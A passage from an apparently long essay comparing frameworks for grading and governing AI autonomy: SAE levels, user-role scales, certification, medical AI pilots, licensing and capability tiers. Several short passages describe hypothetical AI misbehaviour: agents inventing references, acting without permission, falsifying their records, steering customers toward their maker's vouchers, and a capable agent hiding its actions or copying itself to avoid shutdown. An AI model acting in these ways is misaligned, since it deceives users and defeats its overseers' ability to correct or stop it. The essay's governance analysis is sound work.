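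Levels 3 and 4 differ in who deals with trouble. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* similarly distinguishes between trips where, for safety, you must drive when prompted and trips where you must do so only to reach your destination.

The "set conditions" are what engineers call the operational design domain, the conditions in which a feature is designed to work. They are the driving version of operating limits and, according to ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, can include limits on geography, traffic, speed and type of road. A slow shuttle that runs around one campus with nobody at the wheel is at Level 4, while a system that steers and brakes on motorways across a continent under a driver's supervision is at Level 2. The shuttle has more autonomy, although the other system works in far more places. Breadth affects the level only at the top, where the step from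 Level 4 to Level 5 removes the restrictions and so increases generality.

A feature's level also depends on its design, regardless of how people use it. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on. The feature stays at Level 1 because that person still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. A safety inspector would care at least as much about the neglect as about the feature's level.

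SAE International's J3016 lists "autonomous" among the terms that people should stop using for these systems. SAE says that the standard is descriptive and sets no requirements, but it also hopes the levels will help legislators decide which vehicles a law covers. The levels can therefore become part of a law, although the standard does not address when a car deserves the next level.

### One request, five roles

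Feng and colleagues define their five levels by what the user still has to do as one of the following: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They apply all five roles to their example, the request about the economic effects of generative AI. In each case, the agent has a model that can use a computer; tools for browsing, running code and writing documents; and an ordinary computer that it shares with the user.

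At the operator level, the user decides to read some reports first and look for data later. As the user works, the agent suggests search terms in the browser and then lines of code in the editor. It summarises a report when the user clicks a button.

When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. They divide the work, so the user might hand over the reading but keep the data analysis. When the agent can't open an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can take over the agent's work at any moment, for example if it starts inventing references.

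A user in the consultant role may no longer be able to take over the work. The agent does the whole job and asks the user for advice, for example about which references to trust. The user can pause the agent, comment on the draft, or ask to see the research questions before the agent uses any data. The agent then rewrites its plan.

At the approver level, the agent displays its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs permission to act. It lists the websites that require a login, asks the user for the passwords, and skips any articles it still can't open. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document in bullet points and waits for a yes or no. At the consultant level, it would instead ask the user an open question about what the report should contain.

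When the user is an observer, the agent delivers a finished report. The agent changes its own plan as it learns more, works around obstacles and chooses the format. The user can only read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch.

The example shows that a developer can reduce autonomy without making the model worse. It is less convincing about increasing autonomy. An agent that cannot tell a good dataset from a bad one would also deliver a report at the observer level, but it would be a bad one. Feng and colleagues say that a weak agent can still work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Capability therefore limits how much autonomy is useful, and the limit varies by task.

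They doubt that the observer level is worth its risks in most cases, because small errors can build up over many steps. They make two exceptions: tasks where the user's involvement would make the result worse, for instance because the material is too complex for a person to follow, and closed test environments, where mistakes don't affect the outside world.

The term "consultant" means different things on different autonomy scales. Morris and colleagues name their levels after the AI's role, so their consultant is a system that helps only when someone calls on it. Feng and colleagues use the term for a person who advises an agent that runs the job.

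### Certifying a level of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. The developer would send a working copy of the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, along with an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or a new setting could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, though a small change might get a quicker review.

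Developers could use agents' certified autonomy levels to choose a better mix for a team. If every agent is at the operator level, they all wait for someone to give them work. If every agent is at the observer level, they may hardly communicate, which makes the team hard to steer or audit.

Certificates might also improve companies' safety tests, many of which check whether an AI system can complete a dangerous task alone. Suppose an observer-level agent passes a test of whether it can earn its own revenue, while an approver-level agent fails because it stops to ask permission. Feng and colleagues point out that the two are about equally risky if the second agent succeeds as soon as a user clicks "approve".

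The certifier needs a way to measure autonomy separately from capability. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which the tester chooses a pass mark and first runs the agent with no help. If the agent passes, it is at the observer level. If it doesn't, the tester repeats the tasks while giving approvals, then while giving advice, and so on until it passes. Its level is set by the least involvement it needed to pass. Reading the agent's code takes little effort, but it doesn't show how the agent and its user work together.

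Suppose the general agent settles 72% of test complaints correctly alone, 85% with approvals, 93% with advice and 96% with a collaborator. If the pass mark T is 90%, the agent is at the consultant level. Raising T to 95% would move it down to collaborator, and lowering T to 70% would move it up to observer, even though the agent itself would be the same.

A more serious difficulty is that the test measures how much help an agent needs, while the certificate is about how much it will do without asking. An agent that never consults anyone and scores 72% alone would still get the consultant grade with T at 90%. In use, it would keep acting alone and get 28% of complaints wrong. The outside body would have to catch this when it checked the autonomy case. A more direct test would give the agent tasks that require permission, leave its requests unanswered, and count how often it goes ahead anyway.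 This would measure autonomy because the result would depend on whether the agent waited, not on how capable it was.

### Four dimensions instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each agent a profile that scores its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much the agent can affect its environment, and how much that environment matters. Goal complexity rises from a single direct aim to many connected subgoals that the agent has to balance and put in order.

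The efficacy score comes from a grid that combines the agent's impact with its type of environment. Impact ranges from only observing to reshaping the surroundings. The environment can be simulated, mediated (where the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. An agent with limited impact scores 1 in a simulation and 3 in the physical world. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in any environment.

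| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A single scale would treat AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alike because they have the same autonomy, even though AlphaGo can only place stones on a simulated board and Claude can operate a computer. The Waymo car has the most autonomy of the four systems but is less general than either language model. Four examples are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a more general system doesn't always have more autonomy in practice.

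Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use each score for a different decision. They use the autonomy score to help decide how closely to monitor an agent, and the efficacy score to help decide how strong the safety measures should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the agent is pursuing the right thing. A tester can compare a summary with one that a person wrote, but has no similar reference for a long plan with many trade-offs. Generality helps decide between rules for one industry and rules for all of them. Because new tools or a new use can change any of the scores, they recommend reassessing agents regularly in each setting where people use them.

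The profile is more informative than a single number, but its scales have problems. A payment from the general agent has no natural place in the grid, because it isn't a simulation, doesn't go through a person and doesn't move a physical object. The autonomy scale also depends partly on how many tasks a system does. Level 1 is for a system that automates a single task, and level 3 is for one that does most tasks independently. The refund program is therefore near the bottom, even though it pays customers all day with nobody involved. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the same program is at the approver level, one below the top, because it refers only the cases it can't settle to a clerk. A rule that mentioned "high autonomy" would have to specify the scale.

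### The case against levels

Some of the strongest criticism of levels came from people who wanted more autonomy. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a Defense Science Board task force advising the US Secretary of Defense, concluded that the military was making too little use of proven functions such as automated landing. The task force also reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and judged them counter-productive, because they focused on the computer instead of on how the computer and its operator work together, and because they implied that a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission.

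An unmanned aircraft can operate at several levels of autonomy at once, and those levels can change during a flight. It might follow its planned route alone while a person decides where to point the camera, then fly home without human approval if the radio link fails. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to abandon levels. Designers would instead specify which functions belong to the computer and which to a person, for each phase of a mission and each rank from vehicle operator to commander.

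Bradshaw and colleagues extend this criticism, arguing that levels of autonomy can't always be ranked. For example, one agent might choose its own goals but ask before every payment, while another pays without asking but only for reasons on a manager's list. Neither is clearly more autonomous. They also argue that autonomy depends on the setting. A thermostat works well alone in a house but would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica.

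Bradshaw and colleagues quote the task force's complaint that engineers had turned Sheridan's levels from a description of how a system worked into a roadmap for development. Staging is also a roadmap, so the same complaint applies to it. A firm that plans to move its agent from the approver level to the observer level by the summer may work on removing the clerk when it would do better to improve what the clerk sees.

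*Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) focuses more on change over time. It describes credit-scoring programs that started as support for human decisions and gradually came to make them as reviewers deferred to the scores, yet were never reclassified. Engin and Hand would detect such changes by separately tracking who makes the decision, how far the process runs without a person, and who is accountable for the result. A fraud program that runs all day but only flags suspicious payments needs lighter safeguards than the same program with the power to decline them.

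Engin and Hand still want to keep categories. Doctors measure body mass index on a continuous scale but use cut-offs at 25 and 30 to decide on treatment, and lenders adjust their cut-offs as the economy changes. Engin and Hand want AI regulators to set thresholds in the same way and revise them deliberately. They admit that changing the rules too often would leave firms unsure what to do. Their argument is compatible with autonomy levels, as long as someone keeps checking whether each system still belongs at its assigned level.

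### Levels for each task

Defenders of levels can answer much of this by giving a level to each task instead of each system. J3016 already works this way. A car may have one feature at Level 2 and another at Level 4, and its level at any moment is that of the feature in use. ExxonMobil's reviewers similarly grade a system for one job. The general agent could be observer-level for looking up orders, approver-level for refunds and operator-level for letters about injuries. Levels can also change with circumstances, so that a clerk approves every reply during a product recall.

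This doesn't satisfy every objection, since Bradshaw and colleagues also care about teamwork, which no list of separate tasks describes. But a scale can be useful without being complete. An interviewee defending the SAE levels in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) called them a convention that could have been different, and said critics couldn't have the argument without them. Likewise, for premise 2, people can divide autonomy into usable levels for a defined task, as long as they name the scale and check what happens in practice.

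Setting a level for each task is more complicated than setting one for the whole agent. "This agent is at level 3" fits on a label, and a customer or a legislator can remember it. If the retailer divides the agent's work into twelve tasks with five possible levels each, it has to make twelve decisions, and there are about 244 million possible combinations. Nobody needs to consider every combination, but testing them all is impossible, and some are dangerous in ways that don't show when each setting is considered separately. For example, the retailer might let the agent update customers' bank details on its own because mistakes are easy to correct, and pay refunds under $50 on its own because the sums are small. A fraudster could then write in posing as a customer, get the agent to change the bank details, and ask for a refund.

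Someone also has to decide where one task ends and another begins. That is fairly easy in a car, which has a few features that the driver switches on and off. The general agent moves from reading to judging to paying within seconds, and it may do things that aren't on the list. If it offers an unhappy customer an $80 voucher, the retailer has to decide whether that was a reply or a payment. The safe rule is to require approval for anything not on the list, but the retailer bought a general agent to handle complaints that nobody had thought to list, and a clerk would have to approve its response to each one.

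## Greater capability as a reason to permit more autonomy

If a clerk has to approve every response that isn't on the list, the retailer pays for two readings of each letter and the customer waits for both. The permissive rule would drop these approvals as the system improves. In its crude form, the rule gives a better system more freedom, whatever the job. Under a more defensible version, the owner should remove the check on a task if the system gets better results alone than with a person checking it.

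### Six roles for an AI system

Morris and colleagues describe six roles for AI, from no role to fully autonomous agent. They use the rows and columns of their grid to show which capability levels "unlock" each role.

| Role | Who does what | Possible with | Likely with | Risks it introduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | – | – | Those that already exist |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts, such as checking grammar | Emerging narrow | Competent narrow | Loss of skills, disrupted industries |
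| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Competent narrow | Expert narrow, Emerging general | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals and agree on goals and tasks | Emerging general | Expert narrow, Competent general | Emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | AI leads, while a person gives feedback or does subtasks | Exceptional narrow | Expert general | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, a decline in people's sense of being special |
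| 5. Agent | AI works with full autonomy | – | Exceptional or Superhuman general | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues say a capability level "unlocks" a role for AI when people could possibly, or would probably, deploy AI successfully in that role and adopt it. That is a forecast about use, and a product can sell well without being safe. Firms have also given AI autonomy faster than the table would suggest. If GPT-6.2 Astra is a Competent general system, its likely role in the table is collaborator, but most firms in the survey that Help Net Security reported already let AI take actions that used to need approval.

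In the table, narrow systems usually need a higher performance level than general ones for the same level of autonomy. For example, AI is likely to serve as a consultant with an Emerging general system or an Expert narrow one. Morris and colleagues explain that general systems develop unevenly, so one that is Emerging overall may be Competent or Expert at some tasks, and people can use it for those. A narrow system doesn't have other, stronger tasks that people could use it for instead.

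Most of this difference would disappear if people graded each task separately. Suppose the retailer's general agent is Emerging overall but Expert at summarising letters. A manager who uses it for summaries is relying on Expert work, just as with an Expert narrow summariser. But the manager can't tell from the overall grade which tasks the agent does at Expert level, so "Emerging general is enough for a consultant" is poor advice for anyone who hasn't tested the agent on the task they want it to do.

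### Knowing when to ask

Morris and colleagues think the three highest roles may work well only if the system can also identify when it needs human help, model what people think, and use social and emotional skills. Identifying when it needs help depends partly on calibration, which is the system's ability to predict how well it will do a task and to judge afterwards how well it did.

Calibration can matter more than accuracy. Suppose the general agent would settle 90 of 100 complaints correctly and may pass ten to a clerk who always gets them right. If it can tell which ten it would get wrong, no errors remain. If it picks ten at random, it will on average pass on one of its mistakes and make the other nine. A weaker agent that would get 80 right also leaves no errors if it recognises the 20 it would get wrong and passes them all on, although the clerk then has twice as much work.

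Asking too often is also a fault. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the FDA would test whether such a device is falsely confident and whether it defers to clinicians when it should. A device that sent every patient to the emergency department would also do badly.

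### A ceiling or an entitlement

Morris and colleagues leave designers free to choose less autonomy than a system's capability allows. They think people will still have reasons to drive cars with no automation after fully self-driving ones are widely available, such as teaching a learner, holding a driving test, having fun, or bad weather that stops the sensors from working. Similarly, they say developers might build AGI and then choose not to run it autonomously.

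Capability can be treated as a ceiling on autonomy or as an entitlement to it. As a ceiling, a system's grade sets the most autonomy it may have, and other considerations decide how much of that it gets. If the grade is instead an entitlement, it is enough to earn the autonomy, and anyone who wants to give the system less has to justify the restriction. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, calls it a category error to treat capability as permission. A robot that can run a warehouse alone has the same abilities in a care home, but having them does not authorise it to work alone there.

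The framework that ExxonMobil staff published in July 2026 uses capability as a ceiling. Its two scales have five steps each.

| Step | Capability (C) | Permitted autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single model, such as one that forecasts a market from past data | Reactive execution |
| 2 | Combines a model's output with other information, but plans and acts little | Advice only, with people taking every action |
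| 3 | "Junior operator": analyses a dataset on request, writing and running its own code | Acts under supervision, with approval for consequential steps |
| 4 | "Senior operator": produces a whole market report from a stated goal | Carries out open-ended work unsupervised |
| 5 | "Manager": runs for long periods, monitoring itself and adapting | Delegated operational authority |

The capability grade sets the highest level of autonomy a system may get. Reviewers then ask what harm an error could do, whether anyone could undo it and who would be accountable, and they can lower the permitted level based on the answers. For example, a system graded C4 may get A4 at most, and only A2 or A3 if the answers are bad.

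For example, when someone asks ExxonMobil's data-engineering agent to find and fix gaps in the company's drilling data, a supervising agent divides the work among specialised agents. One finds the gap, another reads the logs to work out the cause, and another starts a job that fills in the missing data. Each specialist is a C3, but the reviewers grade the combined system C4 because it plans several steps towards a goal. It isn't a C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor itself and adapt.

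The company nevertheless runs it at A3, where a supervisor watches the results and approves the consequential repairs. A bad refill could corrupt data downstream, lower data quality without anyone noticing, or waste computing power. The reviewers accepted A3 because people can check the output against known data, each specialist takes only three or four steps, and the supervisor can reverse repairs. They would also have accepted A2, where the system recommends repairs and people carry them out. The company could start at A2 and move up to A3 once it had better tools for undoing mistakes, without grading the system again.

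Reversibility is less reassuring than it seems because people can undo a silent error only after they find it. By then, other systems may have used the bad data for weeks. The supervisor's main contribution at A3 may be noticing that something has gone wrong.

The cap also had little effect in this case. Risk determined the permitted level, as it did for the tool that helps ExxonMobil's engineers review field reports, and both systems ended up one step below their caps. The framework allows a system to work at its cap if people understand the risks and manage them well. A cap would restrict the permitted level if a manager wanted a junior operator to run open-ended work alone. Caps help rule out such requests early, but the grades mostly describe kinds of work, so reviewers still have to find out how often the system gets the work right.

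### When a second opinion makes things worse

The boldest recent argument for the permissive rule comes from medicine. In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predicted that autonomous AI would be ready for some, maybe many, clinical workflows by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out their evidence. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. The essay also cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that combined people with AI. Working together improved results when people did better than the AI, but when the AI did better, adding a person made its results significantly worse.

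Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports Emanuel's explanation that a doctor who corrects a system that is right 99.9% of the time can also introduce errors. Three quantities determine whether the doctor helps:

- e is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong.
- d is the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and corrects.
- f is the share of the system's correct decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

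Review reduces the number of errors only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f.

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a system's errors and spoils 1% of its correct decisions. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, then in 10,000 decisions the reviewer corrects 500 errors and adds 90. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, the same reviewer corrects five errors and adds about 100, leaving about ten times as many errors as there would be without review.

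This is a good argument for removing some checks, and it doesn't require the system to be perfect. But it assumes all errors are equally serious. If one of the five corrected errors would have killed a patient and the 100 new ones each cause a needless blood test, most patients would want the reviewer. A hospital could also let the reviewing doctor send a case for a second opinion but not overrule the system alone, which would spoil fewer good decisions.

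The main objection is that the evidence comes mostly from simulated cases. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about AI, said for this reason that the claim about outperforming doctors "remains unproven", and Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real clinics. Two of the essay's co-authors also have financial interests in the field. Neal Khosla runs an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI. One of the essay's stronger results comes from a randomised trial with real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. But that system did one narrow job, so the result offers little evidence on whether to give a general system more autonomy.

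Results can also look different once a system is in use. Doctronic runs a pilot in Utah in which AI renews prescriptions. The company said its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time (Fortune, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in the pilot's first five months. The sample was small, the doctors worked with Doctronic, and some of the disagreements may have been the doctors' mistakes. Still, a regulator who had removed the doctors because of the 99.2% figure would not have learned about the disagreements.

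### What needless approvals cost

Requiring human approval can also prevent people from getting help at all. Alon Bergman, a health economist, makes this argument in an interview with Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. His example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. If a clinician has to approve everything an AI does there, the number of patients the clinic can treat still depends on the supply of clinicians. AI that assists clinicians can stretch that supply, but Bergman thinks it can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, and that only a system that handles some cases alone adds enough capacity.

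Whether autonomy is worthwhile depends on the alternative. A system that makes slightly more mistakes than a good doctor may still be better than waiting three weeks to see one. A retailer that can hire another clerk has a weaker case for autonomy.

It is hard to tell which approvals are needless, because a clerk who never changes a payment may have stopped reading them. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a specialist who thinks a lump in a patient's thyroid is harmless, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. Agreeing with the tool could lead to unnecessary treatment, but the specialist who overrules it faces extra paperwork, and blame if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon concludes that requiring a clinician's approval shifts responsibility from developers to doctors and isn't a reliable safeguard. This weakens the case for routine approval as a protection, but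 it doesn't show that the system would be safe without it.

An owner can stop requiring approval for most of an AI system's actions and still check a sample of them. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors will eventually check as few as 10% of its prescriptions, once a month. The company's chief executive defended the pilot by pointing out that acne creams carry little risk. That argument is about stakes rather than capability, so it would justify giving a fairly simple program the same freedom.

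### The parallel with professional licences

Society already gives people autonomy based on tested competence. A medical graduate passes examinations, works under supervision and then treats patients without asking permission each time. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose something similar for AI. They note that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. An examiner can test a lung-scan classifier on thousands of scans, but can't list everything a patient might ask a general system. Licensing bodies have the same problem with doctors, so they test a sample of what a doctor needs to know and then watch the doctor work.

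Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a licensing scheme for AI with an equivalent for each part of a doctor's licence. The AI system takes national examinations and then does a supervised "residency" at an approved centre. Its licence specifies which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow, the developer reruns the tests every year, and a board can suspend or revoke the licence.

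Bergman, Emanuel and a third co-author proposed a more specific version in April 2026. The system would have to match the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. After its supervised period, it might get a licence, lasting a year or two, to take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. In both proposals, capability limits how much autonomy a system can get. The system must pass the examination, but passing doesn't entitle it to do everything the examination covered.

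The parallel with licensing is weakest on character. Licensing bodies assess honesty as well as competence, so an applicant with excellent marks and a fraud conviction may not get a licence. The law also expects loyalty from anyone who acts on another person's behalf. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) finds that duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest are missing from computer science's theory of agents. Suppose a payments company built the retailer's general agent, and the agent steers customers towards refunds in that company's own vouchers. An examination in refund law would not reveal this, because the agent could still settle every complaint correctly.

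A good record might substitute for a test of character, as it partly does for people. But *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI agents might erase or falsify their records if nobody builds a reliable system for keeping them. People can lie about their records too, though a doctor who does so risks losing their career. The paper also suggests licensing AI agents in fields such as law and finance. Revoking a model's licence costs its developer money, but whether that affects how the next model behaves depends on how the developer responds.

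A licence also makes someone answerable for mistakes. Under Bressman and colleagues' scheme, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for a system with a restricted licence, and developers would become liable as its autonomy increased. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), an editorial on the proposal, calls the question of who should bear liability "thorny". Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (August 2026) described it as still largely unaddressed.

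Utah's pilots show how a state can give AI systems autonomy before the other parts of a licence are in place. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company kept to its contract. Doctronic does have malpractice insurance that covers its AI. Nolla's prescriptions carry a clinician's name, although no clinician writes them. Legislators could fix these arrangements by making developers liable, since a company can pay damages whether or not its product has a character, but they have no comparable way to fill the gap in the examination.

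### Full autonomy assumes alignment

Morris and colleagues' definition of the top role has the same gap. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that acts in an aligned way without continuous oversight and consults people when it should. Their tests of generality would cover consulting people, because they count knowing when to ask as a capability, but would not establish that the system acts in an aligned way. A system could be better than 99% of skilled adults at most tasks and still fall short of the definition by pursuing something its owner never intended.

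Their table nevertheless lists only Exceptional or Superhuman general performance as unlocking the role, and it lists misalignment among the risks the role introduces. These are consistent if the risk is that an owner will give full autonomy to a system that has the performance but not the alignment. The table therefore can't support premise 3 at the top level, because it assumes the safe behaviour that capability is supposed to predict. Even if the retailer waited until its general agent reached the Exceptional row before removing every approval requirement, it would still need separate evidence that the agent was trying to do what the retailer wanted.

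## Greater capability as a reason to restrict autonomy

Supporters of the restrictive rule make the developer responsible for showing that a system is trying to do what its owner wants, though evidence of this is hard to get. Under the best version of their rule, which doesn't treat skill itself as a fault, the more damage a system could do if something went wrong, the more its developer has to prove before anyone lets it act alone.

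A system can become more reliable and more dangerous at the same time. Suppose a retailer uses a weak agent that goes seriously wrong in one task in 1,000, and each failure costs $50 because the agent can't do anything worse. A stronger agent goes wrong in only one task in 100,000, but it can combine email, records and payments so effectively that a failure costs $1 million. The expected loss per task rises from 5 cents to $10, even though failures are a hundred times rarer.

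Greater capability may not make the worst failures rarer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that as AI agents become more capable, people are more likely to lose control of them, and the consequences get worse. An agent can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running and controls more resources. If the retailer tells an agent to keep the number of open complaints low, the agent has some reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't close complaints once it was off. A weak agent can do little to prevent a shutdown, but a more capable one might hide what it is doing or copy itself to another computer.

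### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the most serious danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, which he reads as the meaning of the letters AGI. In March 2025 he wrote that only humans had high levels of all three.

If an AI system isn't autonomous, a person has to carry out what it suggests. If it is narrow, people know in advance what kinds of thing it will do. If it isn't very intelligent, people can usually notice its mistakes and outwit it if they have to. A system that is autonomous, general and very intelligent gives people none of these advantages. It could also replace a person entirely, and its owner could copy it or speed it up, which nobody can do with an employee.

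Aguirre wants governments to prevent this combination until developers can show that they can control it. Governments would cap the computing power used for AI, mainly to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond all human ability, and set stricter safety rules for systems with more of the three properties. Because such rules take years to pass, he would start by changing liability law. A company whose system had all three properties would have to pay for any harm the system did, even if nobody could show that the company had been careless. Grossly negligent executives would be personally liable. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or reliably controllable. Aguirre hopes that most companies would then build safer systems.

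### The five tiers

The Future of Life Institute's proposal of February 2025 has a test for each property:

- **Autonomy** is strong if a system can do tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. Driverless cars and trading bots pass, but GPT-4 doesn't.
- **Generality** is strong if a system has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. GPT-4 and MuZero pass, but AlphaFold and driverless cars don't.
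- **Intelligence** is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do so across a broad range. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's o3 model pass, but GPT-4 and Siri don't.

The number of strong properties determines the tier, except that computing power alone puts a system in tier 4.

| Tier | Strong properties | Required before training | Required before use |
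|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | A safety audit, in which testers try to make the system misbehave |
| 2 | Two | Registration with a national authority | Official approval of the company's estimate that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | Three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Official certification of a mathematical proof that the system is controllable, secure and resistant to misuse, and has a permanent kill switch |
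| 4 | Any number, if above a computing limit | A ban until governments agree to lift the limit | The same ban |

The tier 2 requirement resembles the rules for nuclear power. US regulators approve a plant only if the company's own study puts the risk of a meltdown below one in a million per year.

The computing limits are 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second in use, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, by an estimate Aguirre cites, so the training limit is about 50 times higher. The limit on speed corresponds to roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Aguirre estimates that o3 needed about that speed to solve puzzles from an early ARC-AGI test as quickly as a person. Under the cap, a system like o3 could therefore solve hard puzzles about as fast as a person, but not much faster.

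Better algorithms would weaken both limits. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If large models followed that trend, a developer could get the results of 10^27 operations from about 10^25 after five years, because 2.5^5 is about 98. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to get the same protection.

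### Five systems, from AlphaFold to a current agent

The Future of Life Institute assigns tiers to the first three systems below. It lists driverless cars as autonomous but not general, without giving a tier. The last two placements are inferences from its tests.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes | 1 | Stated |
| GPT-3 | No | Yes | No | 1 | Stated |
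| o3 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Stated |
| Driverless car | Yes | No | If it drives as well as an expert | 1 or 2 | Partly inferred |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with a browser and a payment account | Yes | Yes | Probably | 3, or 4 if above a computing limit | Inferred |

Driverless cars show a problem with counting intelligence as a risk. Under the tiers, a car that drives as well as an expert needs an approved estimate of its risk, while one that drives like a learner needs only an audit. Most pedestrians would want the stricter requirement to apply to the worse driver, even though existing traffic law would still cover both cars.

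The current agent's tier depends on how strictly officials read the test for intelligence. If o3 was intelligent enough in early 2025, a much stronger model should be too, which would put the agent in tier 3. But the test requires expert performance across a broad range of tasks, and leading models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for ordinary employees. An official who gave more weight to those failures could put the agent in tier 2. The developer would then need an approved estimate, a far weaker requirement than the mathematical proof needed in tier 3. The agent would be in tier 4 if its model took more than 10^27 operations to train. That is plausible for a leading model of 2026, but developers often keep such figures secret.

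### What the count misses

AlphaFold, GPT-3 and a mediocre trading bot are all in tier 1, although each is strong in a different property. Their likely harms have little in common. The bot can lose money when no one is watching it, but AlphaFold can't do anything until a scientist uses its results. Aguirre concedes in a note that simply counting strong properties would sometimes give the wrong tier. He writes that an AI system with expert knowledge of viruses should probably go in a higher tier, even if it is narrow and passive.

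Aguirre warns that pushing one of these properties very far tends to raise the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. His version of the tiers therefore counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. The Future of Life Institute's test doesn't include this condition. The difference matters for o3, which becomes an agent if a programmer connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. Under Aguirre's wording, o3 could move from tier 2 to tier 3 without any change to the model.

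None of the three properties measures what a system has access to, though autonomy partly does, since it includes complex actions in the real world. The retailer's general agent is in the same tier whether it can pay out $50 or $5 million. A manager would probably consider the payout limit before asking how many of the properties the agent has.

The requirement for a proof may be impossible to meet. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification for every possible input. This would work for the retailer's payment software because the program is short and the rule that it must refuse any unapproved transfer taking a customer's total over $50 is precise. But a general agent contains a neural network with billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Someone would also have to define "never resists being switched off" mathematically, covering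 everything from disabling the switch to persuading a clerk not to press it. AI that is good at mathematics can help find a proof, but people still have to decide what it should prove.

The Future of Life Institute responds that developers might not have to verify the network. AI systems could instead write ordinary code that implements what a network has learned, along with a proof that the code is safe. Aguirre accepts that this works today only for quite short programs and simple properties. In his own table, published a month after the Institute's, he replaces the proof for tier 3 with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below a set level. That requirement is more realistic. If the proof is unattainable, developers can't pass through tier 3, and the Institute's version effectively bans systems with all three properties.

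### Tiers based on expected harm

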